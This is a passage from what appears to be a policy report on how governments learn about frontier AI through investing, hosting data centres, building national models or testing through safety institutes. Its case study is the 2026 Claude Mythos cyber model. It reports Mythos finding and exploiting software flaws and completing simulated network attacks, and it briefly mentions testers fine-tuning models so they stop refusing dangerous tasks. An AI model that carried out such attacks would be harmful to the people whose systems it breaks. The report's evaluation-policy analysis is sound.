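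Other Gulf states' positions are smaller, or at least less visible. Forge Global, a marketplace for private shares, lists the Qatar Investment Authority among Anthropic's investors, and the same fund joined xAI's January round. HUMAIN put $3 billion into xAI shortly before xAI merged with Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Governments outside the Gulf also use this route; Singapore's sovereign fund co-led Anthropic's May round, in which MGX was one of many participants (GIC, 2026).

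These totals are for whole funding rounds, and MGX's own share is harder to find. Varghese reports that an MGX spokesperson put the unrealised gain on Anthropic at about $20 billion on 19 November. A gain can't exceed the value of the holding, so the holding was worth at least about $20 billion. If the market valued Anthropic at about $965 billion, as in the May round, MGX owned at least about 2 per cent, and a stake of that size carries very few votes despite its high value.

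The gain is nearly three times South Korea's planned spending on its frontier project, including private money. Investing is the only way of learning about frontier AI that has so far made a government richer, but with $20 billion at stake, Abu Dhabi also has a financial incentive to believe what Anthropic says about its own prospects.

### What a minority shareholder can find out

Anthropic is a Delaware company. Delaware law lets shareholders inspect certain formal records, such as board minutes and annual accounts, if they can show a proper purpose. Investors in private companies usually negotiate broader rights in an investors' rights agreement. This typically gives larger investors annual and quarterly accounts and a budget, and lets them visit the company and question its managers. But the company can normally withhold trade secrets, and these rights usually end when it lists on a stock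 exchange.

A board seat offers much more, because directors can see almost anything that bears on their decisions, including safety problems and release plans. But they must act in the company's interest and can't simply pass its secrets to a ministry. A board observer attends meetings without voting, and the directors can ask the observer to leave before a sensitive discussion.

No Gulf fund is publicly known to have a director or observer on the board of OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, or to have received a technical briefing from any of them. Observers and briefings can be kept private, so there may have been some. Outsiders can now partly check this for Anthropic, because the company included its investors' rights agreement in the exhibits it filed in October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Any government thinking of investing in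 a developer can read in that agreement what Anthropic agreed to tell its shareholders.

Google, a much bigger investor, seems to have had little access. According to Allocations, an investor-services company, court disclosures in early 2025 indicated that Google held about 14 per cent of Anthropic but had no voting rights, board seat or board observer. MGX may have negotiated better terms when it co-led a funding round, but its bargaining position was hardly stronger than Google's. In a message to staff that leaked in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he wanted Gulf money on purely financial terms, and worried that even the hope of future investment could give the investors influence.

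Shareholders can't easily use their votes to gain access to Anthropic. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, explains that a trust elects most of the directors and that a company owned by the founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, where all the other shareholders together couldn't outvote it.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined the board of Abu Dhabi's G42 when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024. This is the best-documented board seat between the Gulf and the American AI industry, and it gave Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest outside investor, a view of Abu Dhabi's plans. Abu Dhabi is not known to have received anything comparable in return.

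### What MGX has probably heard

An investor with billions to spend learns most before it signs a deal, because a company raising money shows serious investors its forecasts, its spending plans and usually some account of future products. The other routes have provided very little of this kind of knowledge.

The little that MGX has revealed suggests that its directors focus mainly on business matters. According to Varghese, their October 2026 board meeting noted strong revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies' possible stock market listings, and SpaceX's growing income from renting out computing capacity. The directors may also have discussed what the next models could do, but a firm would be unlikely to announce that. MGX did say that the May round would support Anthropic's safety and interpretability research, but an investor could repeat that from a press release.

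MGX co-led Anthropic's February funding round about two months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic may have told its lead investors that a model with unusual hacking ability was coming, or it may have told only a few employees. Nobody has said publicly which. If MGX did know, a firm chaired by the UAE's national security adviser had advance notice of one of the year's most important security events.

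The official who chairs MGX might not have been free to use what he heard there. MGX manages outside investors' money as well as Abu Dhabi's. Its $49 billion fund reportedly includes foreign pension funds, and its managers owe duties to all the investors. They also sign confidentiality agreements with the companies they back. The chair will remember what he has heard, but he may not be able to send it to the cyber agency with its source attached.

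A stock market listing narrows the advantage further. American rules restrict listed companies from giving important unpublished information to selected shareholders unless those shareholders agree to keep it secret, and anyone who trades on such information breaks the law. A fund that wants to be able to sell its shares therefore has a reason to avoid private information about the next model. Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, have both listed, so OpenAI is the only one of the three whose investors still get private accounts.

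At the same time, Anthropic's listing has given everyone else a great deal of information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found in the filing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it, and had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. More important for a security ministry, he reads Anthropic's core plan as having AI improve AI, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. An early investor may have heard that months or years before, but since October 2026 an official in any country can read it for free, in a filing where misleading investors carries legal penalties.

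Early access could still be valuable at OpenAI. *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that the company was seeking $30 billion. A month later its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi, one of which concerns Mubadala's investments (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). The deals also cover energy and public services (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Emirati officials will learn what OpenAI's products can do for a permit office, and OpenAI could learn a good deal about how one of its possible investors works.

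### Stargate UAE

The largest Gulf project is a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest AI site outside the United States by capacity. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as part of an agreement between the UAE and US governments, with G42 leading a group of mostly American companies. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that will cost $30 billion.

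G42 is building the site, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reports that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete by early December 2026. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that the site was entering its commissioning phase, in which engineers test the equipment before regular use. So far the UAE has learned how to build such a site, but any claim about what a host can learn from the work inside it is still a forecast.

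At the 2 kilowatts per chip that Mensch gave the French deputies, 200 megawatts would run about 100,000 chips. If each chip reached the speed that SK Telecom got from its B200s, together they could reach California's threshold in about three weeks. A frontier training run could therefore take place in the UAE soon, though it isn't clear that one will. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that the finished cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models, which sounds more like serving users than training.

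To meet US conditions, the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centres, The Straits Times reports. The chips need American export licences. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300-class chips each for G42 and HUMAIN, and required both companies to meet security and reporting rules.

Saudi Arabia's hosting plans are at an earlier stage. HUMAIN's November announcement set a target of 3 gigawatts by 2030, while the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) gave a figure of more than 6 gigawatts two months earlier, without the same deadline. The funding secured so far is for much less capacity. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) describes a state loan of up to $293 million for chips that would draw about 25 megawatts,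 less than 1 per cent of the 2030 target. HUMAIN is a shareholder in Musk's AI business and has also agreed with xAI to build a 500-megawatt site, where it would be the landlord.

### What a host can see

A government that hosts data centres learns about buildings, electricity and deliveries, as the Saudi loans illustrate. The second loan, of up to $373 million, pays for grid connections for up to 1 gigawatt. That is under 1 per cent of Mensch's figure of $50 billion for a gigawatt of computing. The chip loan works out at less than $12 billion per gigawatt, so it probably covers only part of the price. Officials who arranged both loans know how little grid connections cost compared with the computing they will power, and can ask why they so often delay projects.

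The Gulf has also had to learn, as no other host has, how exposed AI data centres are to military attack. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The Straits Times reports that Emirati officials are now likely to spread the project's later phases across the country, and that they are considering air defences and underground halls. They will learn what it costs to protect a gigawatt of computing from missiles, and other governments that want large data centres should ask them about it.

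The host can see much less of what the machines are doing. At Stargate UAE, OpenAI and Oracle will hold the kind of job records that staff at a national supercomputer can see. G42's engineers might still detect a big training run from the electricity meters, because a run keeps thousands of chips near full load for weeks, while demand from users rises and falls with the time of day. They could not learn from the meters what the model could do.

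The American security conditions make this worse by design. They are meant to keep advanced chips and models from people the US government hasn't approved, and Emirati officials are among those closest to the technology. G42 will probably learn more from the chips it controls itself, because its reporting duties require it to know who its customers are.

Owning the computers doesn't necessarily help a government learn about AI either. According to CNAS, an Abu Dhabi government department owns the emirate's Sovereign AI Cloud, but Oracle operates it. That means Oracle's engineers will be the ones who know how the system behaves. The cloud's $3.54 billion budget comes to almost $900,000 for each of its 4,000 or so Blackwell chips. That is three times as much per chip as South Korea has budgeted for newer ones, so most of the money must be for something else, such as software and years of service.

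### Which route teaches most

Governments learn more about the frontier itself by investing than by building or hosting. A fund that co-leads a funding round can hear about a company's finances, computing plans and perhaps unreleased models, which work on Falcon or ALLaM would not reveal. But the fund gets this information second-hand from a company that is asking for its money, and a minority shareholder has no right to test the model.

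Few governments could follow the UAE, whose advantage came from being able to co-lead a $30 billion funding round while Anthropic was still private. A state that buys a few million dollars' worth of Anthropic shares on the stock exchange gets the same filings that anyone can read without buying shares.

Building models remains the better source of methods and judgement, and the UAE's main opportunity is to use what it learns by building to check what it is told as an investor. People who have trained K2-V2 would notice if a developer's forecast was based on implausibly low computing costs or on the best of three attempts. MGX would have to extend its confidentiality agreements to cover them before they could see the forecast, and there is no public sign that it has.

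A fund has the most bargaining power in the weeks before it invests. If MGX joins OpenAI's next funding round, it could first ask to have two engineers from TII or MBZUAI test an unreleased model on tasks they choose, instead of watching a demonstration. OpenAI might refuse, and American officials might object. But OpenAI wants $30 billion and the UAE's electricity, so Abu Dhabi is in a better position to ask than almost any other government.

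## Getting knowledge from engineers to officials: building compared with testing

When a government funds a national model, what the builders learn often doesn't reach officials. The people who learn most from the work are at a company or university, and their contract requires them to deliver a model, so officials mostly hear about the model. Abu Dhabi's engineers and investors may similarly never share what they learn with each other.

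### Where knowledge gets lost

Suppose an engineer on a national model spots the flaw in a claim that a Chinese company trained a leading model for a few million dollars. The engineer has to realise that the government would want to know this, and then find the right official. The official has to understand the point and tell the minister. If each of the four steps works 70 per cent of the time (an invented figure), the minister hears about the flaw 24 per cent of the time. An engineer who already advises the minister skips two of the steps, which raises the chance to 49 per cent.

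Governments can get knowledge to officials more directly by hiring people who have worked on frontier models. Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, the chief scientist and research director of Britain's AI Security Institute, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Such people know things that no national team could have taught them, though what they know about their old employers goes out of date. They may also leave, as the French state's digital specialists tend to do after a few years.

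Secondment partly avoids that problem, because the employee is supposed to come back. But someone at METI will still have to think to question the engineers AIST has lent to Noetra. Sending an official to work in the laboratory for a few months might help the ministry more. The official would learn whom to contact and what to ask, though not how to train a model.

Suppliers also teach officials directly. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in Saudi Arabia in which Nvidia trains government and university scientists to develop and run models. The scientists will presumably learn a lot about Nvidia's products and less about when a competitor's would be a better choice. The University of Cambridge's *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025) urges Britain to build its partnerships around joint development and knowledge transfer requirements,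 which a government could at least enforce.

The shortest route is for one person to hold both a technical and an advisory job. Jade Leung, who previously led OpenAI's governance team, has been both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser. Her colleagues' test results could reach the Prime Minister in one conversation. The drawback is that this route depends heavily on one person, who naturally thinks highly of her own institute's work.

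Parliaments can also hire advisers. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, advised the House of Lords committee that studied language models in 2023 and 2024. But an adviser to one inquiry doesn't educate a whole parliament. The House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records Lord Knight's complaint that most peers leave technology to "a small group of usual suspects".

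Some knowledge can be shared only in classified briefings, because it combines intelligence with secrets that developers have disclosed in confidence. AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, so he can presumably receive both. Engineers on a national model usually have no security clearance, so officials can't explain their concerns to them, which makes it hard to ask them useful questions.

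An official in any ministry or country can read AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report, which draws on two years of testing according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But a public report has to leave out whatever the developers shared in confidence, and it gives officials no way to ask follow-up questions.

### Model builders in safety institutes

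Japan, South Korea and India each have national model projects and an AI safety institute, which could share staff. South Korea's safety institute belongs to ETRI, a state research institute that also joined NC AI's consortium in the national model competition. In Japan, the National Institute of Informatics, which makes LLM-jp, is one of the research bodies that work with the safety institute. India designed its safety institute as a hub that works through universities, and a group of universities builds BharatGen.

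These connections are between organisations, and there is no well-known example of an engineer who trains a national model and also tests foreign ones for the government. ETRI employs around two thousand people, so two of its teams can easily have little contact. Governments would have to make sure that nobody tests a model they helped build. But an LLM-jp engineer could spend one day a week testing GPT-6 Astra or Claude without that conflict of interest, and the safety institute would gain someone who has seen a training run go wrong.

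### Canada's window on the oil industry

In 1975 Canada's parliament set up a national oil company, Petro-Canada, partly to keep the government informed by serving as a "window on the industry". American-owned subsidiaries dominated the oil industry, which in the early 1970s had drastically cut its optimistic estimates of Canadian reserves just as the country became worried about its supply. Both the public and the government had begun to doubt the companies' figures.

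GAO's *Petro-Canada* (1981), a study by staff of the US government's auditor, found that a national oil company could inform officials well by giving them general information about the industry, details of the projects in which it was a partner, and expert help in interpreting other companies' information. But it couldn't serve as a "yardstick" for the true cost of finding and producing oil. The study relied mainly on interviews with Petro-Canada, Canadian officials and private oil companies, so its findings are informed opinion rather than measurement. It noted that the United States sought the same information through disclosure rules and industry advisory groups, but it didn't compare the two approaches.

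A national AI laboratory would probably be an even worse yardstick. SK Telecom couldn't predict the speed of its own chips from DeepSeek's figures, so its costs would be a poor guide to OpenAI's. A laboratory would also provide a smaller window on the industry, because no national laboratory takes part in a frontier developer's training runs, whereas Petro-Canada was a partner in private companies' projects and could see the results.

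Halpern, Plourde and Waverman (1988), in *Petro-Canada*, a study for the Economic Council of Canada, wanted to end the company's window role. Petro-Canada was by then the largest Canadian-owned oil company and stood to gain or lose from energy policy, and they feared it would write that policy to suit itself. Senior civil servants had sat on its board until July 1986, and the study recommended against putting them back because they could face a conflict of interest. It preferred to give more resources to the departments that reviewed the company's plans, where officials had too little time to examine proposals from such a large business.

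The two studies are compatible because the American auditors asked whether a state company could inform its government, while the Canadian economists asked whether the government should trust that information. A French state director at Mistral would face the same tension.

The Canadian government elected in 1984 told Petro-Canada to operate commercially and later began selling shares in the company to private investors. Oil & Gas Journal's *Petro-Canada emerging as a model of state oil company privatization* reports that the rest of the industry had resented the company for its first decade. A government that gets its information by owning a company needs another source once it sells. Saudi Arabia should consider this before it lists HUMAIN.

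Owning the resource doesn't guarantee understanding either. Yew and colleagues write that new contracts in the 1970s gave oil-producing countries more formal control, but that countries unable to scrutinise the oil companies' operations risked having authority in name only. They admit that the comparison with AI is imperfect. Oil companies needed access to a resource the host country had, while AI companies are offering to supply the resource.

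### Why Britain didn't build a model

Britain considered building a national model but chose to test models built by others. In April 2023 the government created the Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million, partly to give the country its own AI capabilities. Its former member at Features and Targets recalls that the taskforce decided against a "BritGPT". By November the taskforce had become the institute now called AISI.

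The idea came up again in February 2024, when the Lords committee urged the government to explore "the options for and feasibility of acquiring a sovereign LLM capability", mainly for use in government departments and public services. The committee thought that commissioning outside developers might work best, a more modest plan than a state laboratory. The Stack's *House of Lords homegrown "sovereign" British LLM plan slammed as "pointless"* reports that Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford specialist in machine learning, replied later that year that competing with American companies to train models like GPT-4 would be "pointless" because of the cost. He wanted the government to support British companies that built medium-sized models and to give them privileged access to national data.

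In June 2026, after the US government blocked access to Anthropic's latest models, Tarassenko asked ministers to fund a British model. According to the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he said that the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, could lead a team to train one for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars", using data from bodies such as the BBC and the Met Office. He declared that he was a senior adviser to the institute. His position had changed less than it might seem, since both times he favoured a modest model with special data over a rival to the American ones.

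His price is plausible. Isambard-AI's total cost, spread over its years of service, comes to a little over £1 per GPU-hour if the machine is always busy. The Swiss team suggests 8.8 million GPU-hours for repeating Apertus, which would therefore cost about £10 million, before salaries and data, and take up nearly a fifth of the machine for a year. Such a model could be a useful fallback, but officials would learn little from it about the American models.

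Ministers have shown little enthusiasm for a state-backed frontier laboratory. When asked about one in early 2026, the AI minister, Narayan, replied that the aim was to secure access to the best global models while expanding computing power, supporting national champions and training people (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). In June the government promised Tarassenko a written answer.

### The report of a £500 million British model

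Some press coverage gives the impression that Britain has since changed its mind. In July 2026, Mobile News' *Vodafone backs AI platform to keep government data off foreign systems* described Lumen Sovereign as Britain's first AI model for keeping sensitive data under government control, and said the government's £500 million Sovereign AI programme was backing it. A reader could easily conclude that the government was spending £500 million on a model.

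The £500 million is for the whole programme, which Narayan (2026) describes as a government venture capital fund for British AI companies. The UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* shows how widely the fund spreads its support. In April 2026 it announced its first investment, in Callosum, which makes software that lets different kinds of chips work together. Six other start-ups received time on public supercomputers, including Cosine, the company behind Lumen Sovereign. The fund was talking to about 30 more firms about computing time, and had set aside £282 million for research and development. EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards First Sovereign AI Contracts Worth £5.1 Million* reports that the fund's first procurement contracts, in December, totalled £5.1 million and went to two companies, neither of them Cosine.

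Each start-up can receive up to 1 million GPU-hours, equivalent to using all of Isambard-AI for just under eight days and worth a little over £1 million at the machine's own cost. At the speed per chip that the Apertus team reached, this would allow about 10^24 operations, a sixth of what Apertus took to train and about a hundredth of California's threshold. Cosine would need far more computing from elsewhere to train a frontier model from scratch, although it describes Lumen Sovereign as one.

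A minister told the Lords in June that the fund had also invested in Cosine, but didn't say how much. BT, HSBC, BAE Systems and others have signed memoranda of understanding to help shape Cosine's model (Constantin, 2026, *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*), but this doesn't mean they have agreed to buy it. So the government supports a British model, but with a small part of a fund that has many other purposes. A minister said in the House of Lords' *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026) that the fund wasn't meant to make Britain self-sufficient. When a peer listed seven countries investing in their own models and asked whether Britain would do the same, she answered with the fund's five priority areas, only one of which is developing models.

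Officials could still learn something from Cosine. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* guarantees computing time to both AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit, which runs the fund. In return for more GPU-hours, the unit could ask Cosine to let AISI test Lumen Sovereign at several stages of training. AISI could then watch abilities develop, which it can rarely do with American models.

### Staff, money and results

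AISI says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its former parent department, DSIT, reports that it has tested more than 30 advanced models, signed access agreements with the major frontier developers and released Inspect, a widely used set of testing tools. National model programmes vary in size, but two of them give a sense of proportion:

| | People | Public money | Results |
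|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Britain | Over 100 technical staff | £66 million a year | Tests of over 30 models, public reports, testing software |
| GPT-NL, Netherlands | About 25 | €13.5 million in total | A Dutch model that beats GPT-3 at summarising |
| SK Telecom, South Korea | 60 contributors to A.X K1 | About 40 billion won for six months of chips in the current round | Two large models within a year |

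Testing can cost as much as building. AISI's annual budget could pay for five projects the size of GPT-NL, or rent chips for all three remaining Korean teams for six months. The 2025 Spending Review promised the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, compared with up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit.

AISI's results, though, are much more relevant to a government that wants to understand frontier AI. Its staff test leading models, including Anthropic's Mythos, before release. The institute also says that its work with developers gives it "privileged access to their development approaches". None of the model programmes in other countries has anything similar.

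Where engineers sit in government also matters. In July 2026 the government broke up DSIT and moved the AI Security Institute (AISI) to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of other departments. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* also announced an AI Taskforce and a prime ministerial adviser on AI. Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs the taskforce, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. AISI claims "direct lines to No. 10" in an August job advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. Reorganisations disrupt working relationships, and recruiters have reason to exaggerate, but there are probably fewer people between AISI's engineers and the Prime Minister than between GPT-NL's engineers and the Dutch cabinet.

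AISI's weakness is that it depends on the companies' goodwill. British law doesn't oblige developers to hand over a model before release, and AISI can't stop a release if it finds something dangerous. In June 2026 a peer asked for a legal power to delay such models, and the minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to handle the risks in their sectors. If the companies withdrew their cooperation, AISI could test only what the public can use, whereas the Dutch can't lose access to GPT-NL in this way.

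### Paying for benchmarks instead of champions

A cheaper proposal is for governments to stop funding champions and write benchmarks instead. Developers like to announce a new model with a record score on a respected test, so a good benchmark can lead them to spend their own money on whatever it measures. Humanity's Last Exam offered $500,000 in prizes for its questions, and developers around the world, including SK Telecom, now report their scores on it.

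Governments could add pressure through purchasing and regulation. A health ministry might refuse to pay for diagnostic software unless the underlying model passed a test that the country's doctors had written in their own language. If the market were large enough, American companies would train their models to pass. A national programme with several such benchmarks might cost $20 million a year, less than a quarter of AISI's budget.

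This argument is mainly about influence. A government would also learn something, because it would have to decide what it wants from AI and would then get a score for every new model. But using a test to influence developers can make it a worse measure, because once they train for it, a higher score may no longer mean a better model. In 2026 OpenAI advised others to stop reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test it had helped create, because models had seen some of the answers. South Korea's ministry had a milder version of this problem with the public index in its competition.

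A ministry could deal with this by publishing one set of questions to steer developers and keeping a second set secret to measure them. It would have to replace the secret questions regularly, and either run them on its own computers or trust the developers not to keep copies.

Question sets also can't replace an institute like AISI. The abilities that worry governments most, such as breaking into a network, appear when a model works for hours with the right tools. In July 2026 AISI warned that cheap tests could understate what models can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A minister who sees a reassuring result should therefore ask how much computing power the testers used.

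The choice between builders and benchmarks is less stark than it sounds, because builders such as LLM-jp and AI Singapore write benchmarks too.

### Whether good testers need to have built models

Supporters of national models reply that testers need somewhere to learn their skills. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) warns that, with a few exceptions such as Mistral and AMI Labs, France offers very limited opportunities to work at the frontier of AI, "whether for designing or evaluating frontier models". It argues that France should keep developing models, partly to attract and keep skilled people.

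Experience of building models helps testers spot misleading scores. Testers also need to do some model training themselves, for example to fine-tune an open-weight model so that it stops refusing dangerous tasks.

But the Council mentions evaluation alongside design, and a well-funded testing institute would be one of the workplaces that France lacks. France's national body for evaluating AI, INESIA, coordinates teams in existing public organisations and has no staff comparable to AISI's. And AISI's leading scientists learned their skills at private laboratories and universities, without a British national model.

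Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so AISI could recruit people with frontier experience who already lived there. Other countries would find this hard to copy. The Netherlands and Thailand have no such laboratory, and a tester's salary may not persuade many people to move from San Francisco. The Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT* proposes a national laboratory for open-source AI, where engineers could practise without trying to match OpenAI. Countries with less money could start by having a few testers repeat parts of the Apertus run.

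A small national model might also be worth funding as a way to train testers. The government would have to write that purpose into the contract, reserve places on the team for its own staff and guarantee them jobs afterwards. It could judge the project by how many of those staff were still testing models for the state three years later, whether or not anyone used the model.

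## What governments knew about Mythos and Fable in 2026

Two events in 2026 provide a test of whether building AI helps a government understand the most advanced systems. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations. In June the US government barred foreign nationals from two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. If governments learn what supporters hope from national programmes, those that had programmes should have foreseen at least one of these events or understood it better than other governments did.

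### Who heard about Mythos first

On 7 April Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, including one flaw that was 27 years old. It had also worked out how to exploit some of them without human help. Anthropic shared the model through Project Glasswing, whose members would use it to repair important software before attackers had a similar model. The company named eleven members, all American, and let about 40 other organisations join.

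The US government knew about Mythos before the public did. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reports that Anthropic had briefed the Commerce Department and the American cyber agency, CISA, and that the National Security Agency received the model. Britain was the only other country to receive it in April, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*. On 21 April Anthropic said it was investigating a report that unauthorised users, members of an online forum, had got into a version of Mythos. If the report was right, they had access to the model before the German, French or Japanese governments did.

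### Britain's tests

AISI published its evaluation about a week after the announcement. It could judge how large a step Mythos was because it had tested models' hacking ability since 2023, using increasingly difficult exercises. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks, whereas Mythos carried out a simulated attack on a whole company network. AISI also found that Mythos was still improving when it reached the testers' limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker with more money might get further. Mythos failed a second simulation, of an industrial site, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so AISI learned little about its skill with industrial equipment.

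AISI also had some warning. In November 2025 it estimated that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months (2.8-fold growth a year). By February 2026 it had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months (nearly sixfold growth a year). Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, and AISI couldn't tell whether the jump would last. British testers therefore knew two months before Mythos was announced that hacking ability was growing much faster than they had thought in the autumn, though they didn't predict Mythos itself. No other government outside the United States is known to have had as good a warning. Other countries could have made a rougher estimate by testing models already on sale.

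AISI soon published much of what Britain learned. In late April, Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Officials in Paris or Delhi could read the main results for free, but they could not query Mythos themselves.

### Germany, Ireland and the European Commission

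Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's cyber agency, the BSI, had no access to Mythos. She instead met Anthropic employees in San Francisco and gained what she called "meaningful insight" into how it works. She concluded that the model's abilities pointed to "a paradigm change in the nature of cyber threats". A meeting like this lets an expert ask about things the published material doesn't cover, but the developer still decides how to answer.

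Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre had even less to go on. It read the technical material Anthropic had published, noted that nobody outside Glasswing could test Mythos, and judged that the model appeared to represent a significant change in how people find and fix flaws. Ireland has no company like Mistral and no supercomputer like JUPITER, yet its public assessment was close to Germany's. Plattner may have learned details she couldn't publish, but a careful reading of the announcement was apparently enough to judge whether Mythos mattered.

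The European Commission met Anthropic at least three times in the two weeks after the announcement but didn't get the model, because the two sides couldn't agree on how to share it. In the meantime, OpenAI offered the EU its latest model, and Mistral was in talks to supply European banks with a cybersecurity model, according to Semafor. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the Commission at the end of May that it would admit ENISA, the EU's cyber agency, to Glasswing. The American order of 12 June ended that plan within days. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, five months after the first announcement, and by then Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1.

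*Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA had already received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber. For a government that Anthropic had turned away, a second American supplier was evidently more useful than anything Europe had built.

### France's cyber agency

Vincent Strubel, who runs the French cyber agency ANSSI, testified under oath on 30 April to the National Assembly inquiry that heard Mensch play down Mythos twelve days later. The inquiry's president asked Strubel whether he had been able to use and evaluate the model. He answered that ANSSI had no access and relied on indirect accounts, and that these called for some caution (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Vincent Strubel*, 2026).

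From those accounts he judged that Mythos was more a milestone in an existing trend than a break from it. He called this predictable and said other developers were already reaching comparable levels. He didn't think a model like Mythos could carry out a complete cyberattack by itself. It could help an attacker find and exploit flaws, but a person would still have to understand the victim's network and put the steps together.

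The last point fits badly with the results AISI had published more than a week earlier, in which Mythos sometimes completed the simulated attack without human help. Strubel may have had well-defended networks in mind, which AISI's test didn't cover. But he didn't mention the British test, and deputies who heard only him would have thought that no model had completed such an attack without human help.

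Strubel was partly right that Mythos was predictable. Anyone who followed AISI's estimates would have expected a better hacking model in the spring of 2026, but not such a large improvement. He kept to his view, telling the Assemblée nationale's defence committee on 13 May that AI speeds up existing trends rather than causing a total break.

Earlier in the April hearing, Strubel had said that France could assess threats for itself, because ANSSI monitors the state's networks and investigates attacks on them. This work gives ANSSI first-hand knowledge about attackers, but it can't cover a model that no attacker has used yet. His practical advice didn't depend on how good Mythos was. Software makers and researchers publish about 50,000 flaws a year, attackers exploit a third of them on the day of publication, and most organisations can't keep up even when attackers don't use AI. He wanted developers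 to use AI tools while they write software, so that fewer flaws reach customers.

France's AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, was more worried about the lack of access. Its note on Mythos, *AI and Cybersecurity*, warned against panic but observed that Anthropic had given the model almost exclusively to American organisations and that this raised the question of whether France and Europe could evaluate AI models. It asked for faster work on a European network of evaluators around INESIA and leading European laboratories.

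### Japan, India, South Korea and the UAE

Japan got access to Mythos through its finance ministry. Satsuki Katayama, the finance minister, met the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, on 12 May. The next day, *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (Yamaguchi, Uranaka and Nussey, 2026) reported that Japan's three largest banks would soon receive the model. On 2 June Katayama announced that the Japanese government and some financial institutions now had it, "as had been agreed" with the US Treasury (Financial Services Agency, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki*, 2026). She would not name the banks. Japan had already started work with GPT-5.5, which she described as a model of similar ability.

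Katayama credited the two finance ministries and didn't mention any of Japan's national models. She said that only companies like Microsoft or Apple could do all the testing themselves, so banks would need outside specialists. A country that has trained engineers on its own models presumably has more of these specialists to hire, even if the models themselves are no use for the testing.

India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, warned the heads of the country's banks about Mythos in April. Free Press Journal's *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access* reports that officials then sought access for Indian companies from both the US government and Anthropic. In early May, Anthropic's Indian staff held online meetings with the finance and IT ministries and the national cyber agency, CERT-In, according to Business Today (2026). The government also reportedly asked Anthropic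 to host its models in India.

India began checking its own systems before it had the model. By late May the software companies Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services were testing their financial and government software in a secure environment, and Infosys was preparing patches for its widely used banking software, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026). Outlook Business reports that CERT-In was testing the national identity system, Aadhaar, and government login systems. This was ordinary security work by people who knew the software. Neither report names Sarvam or BharatGen.

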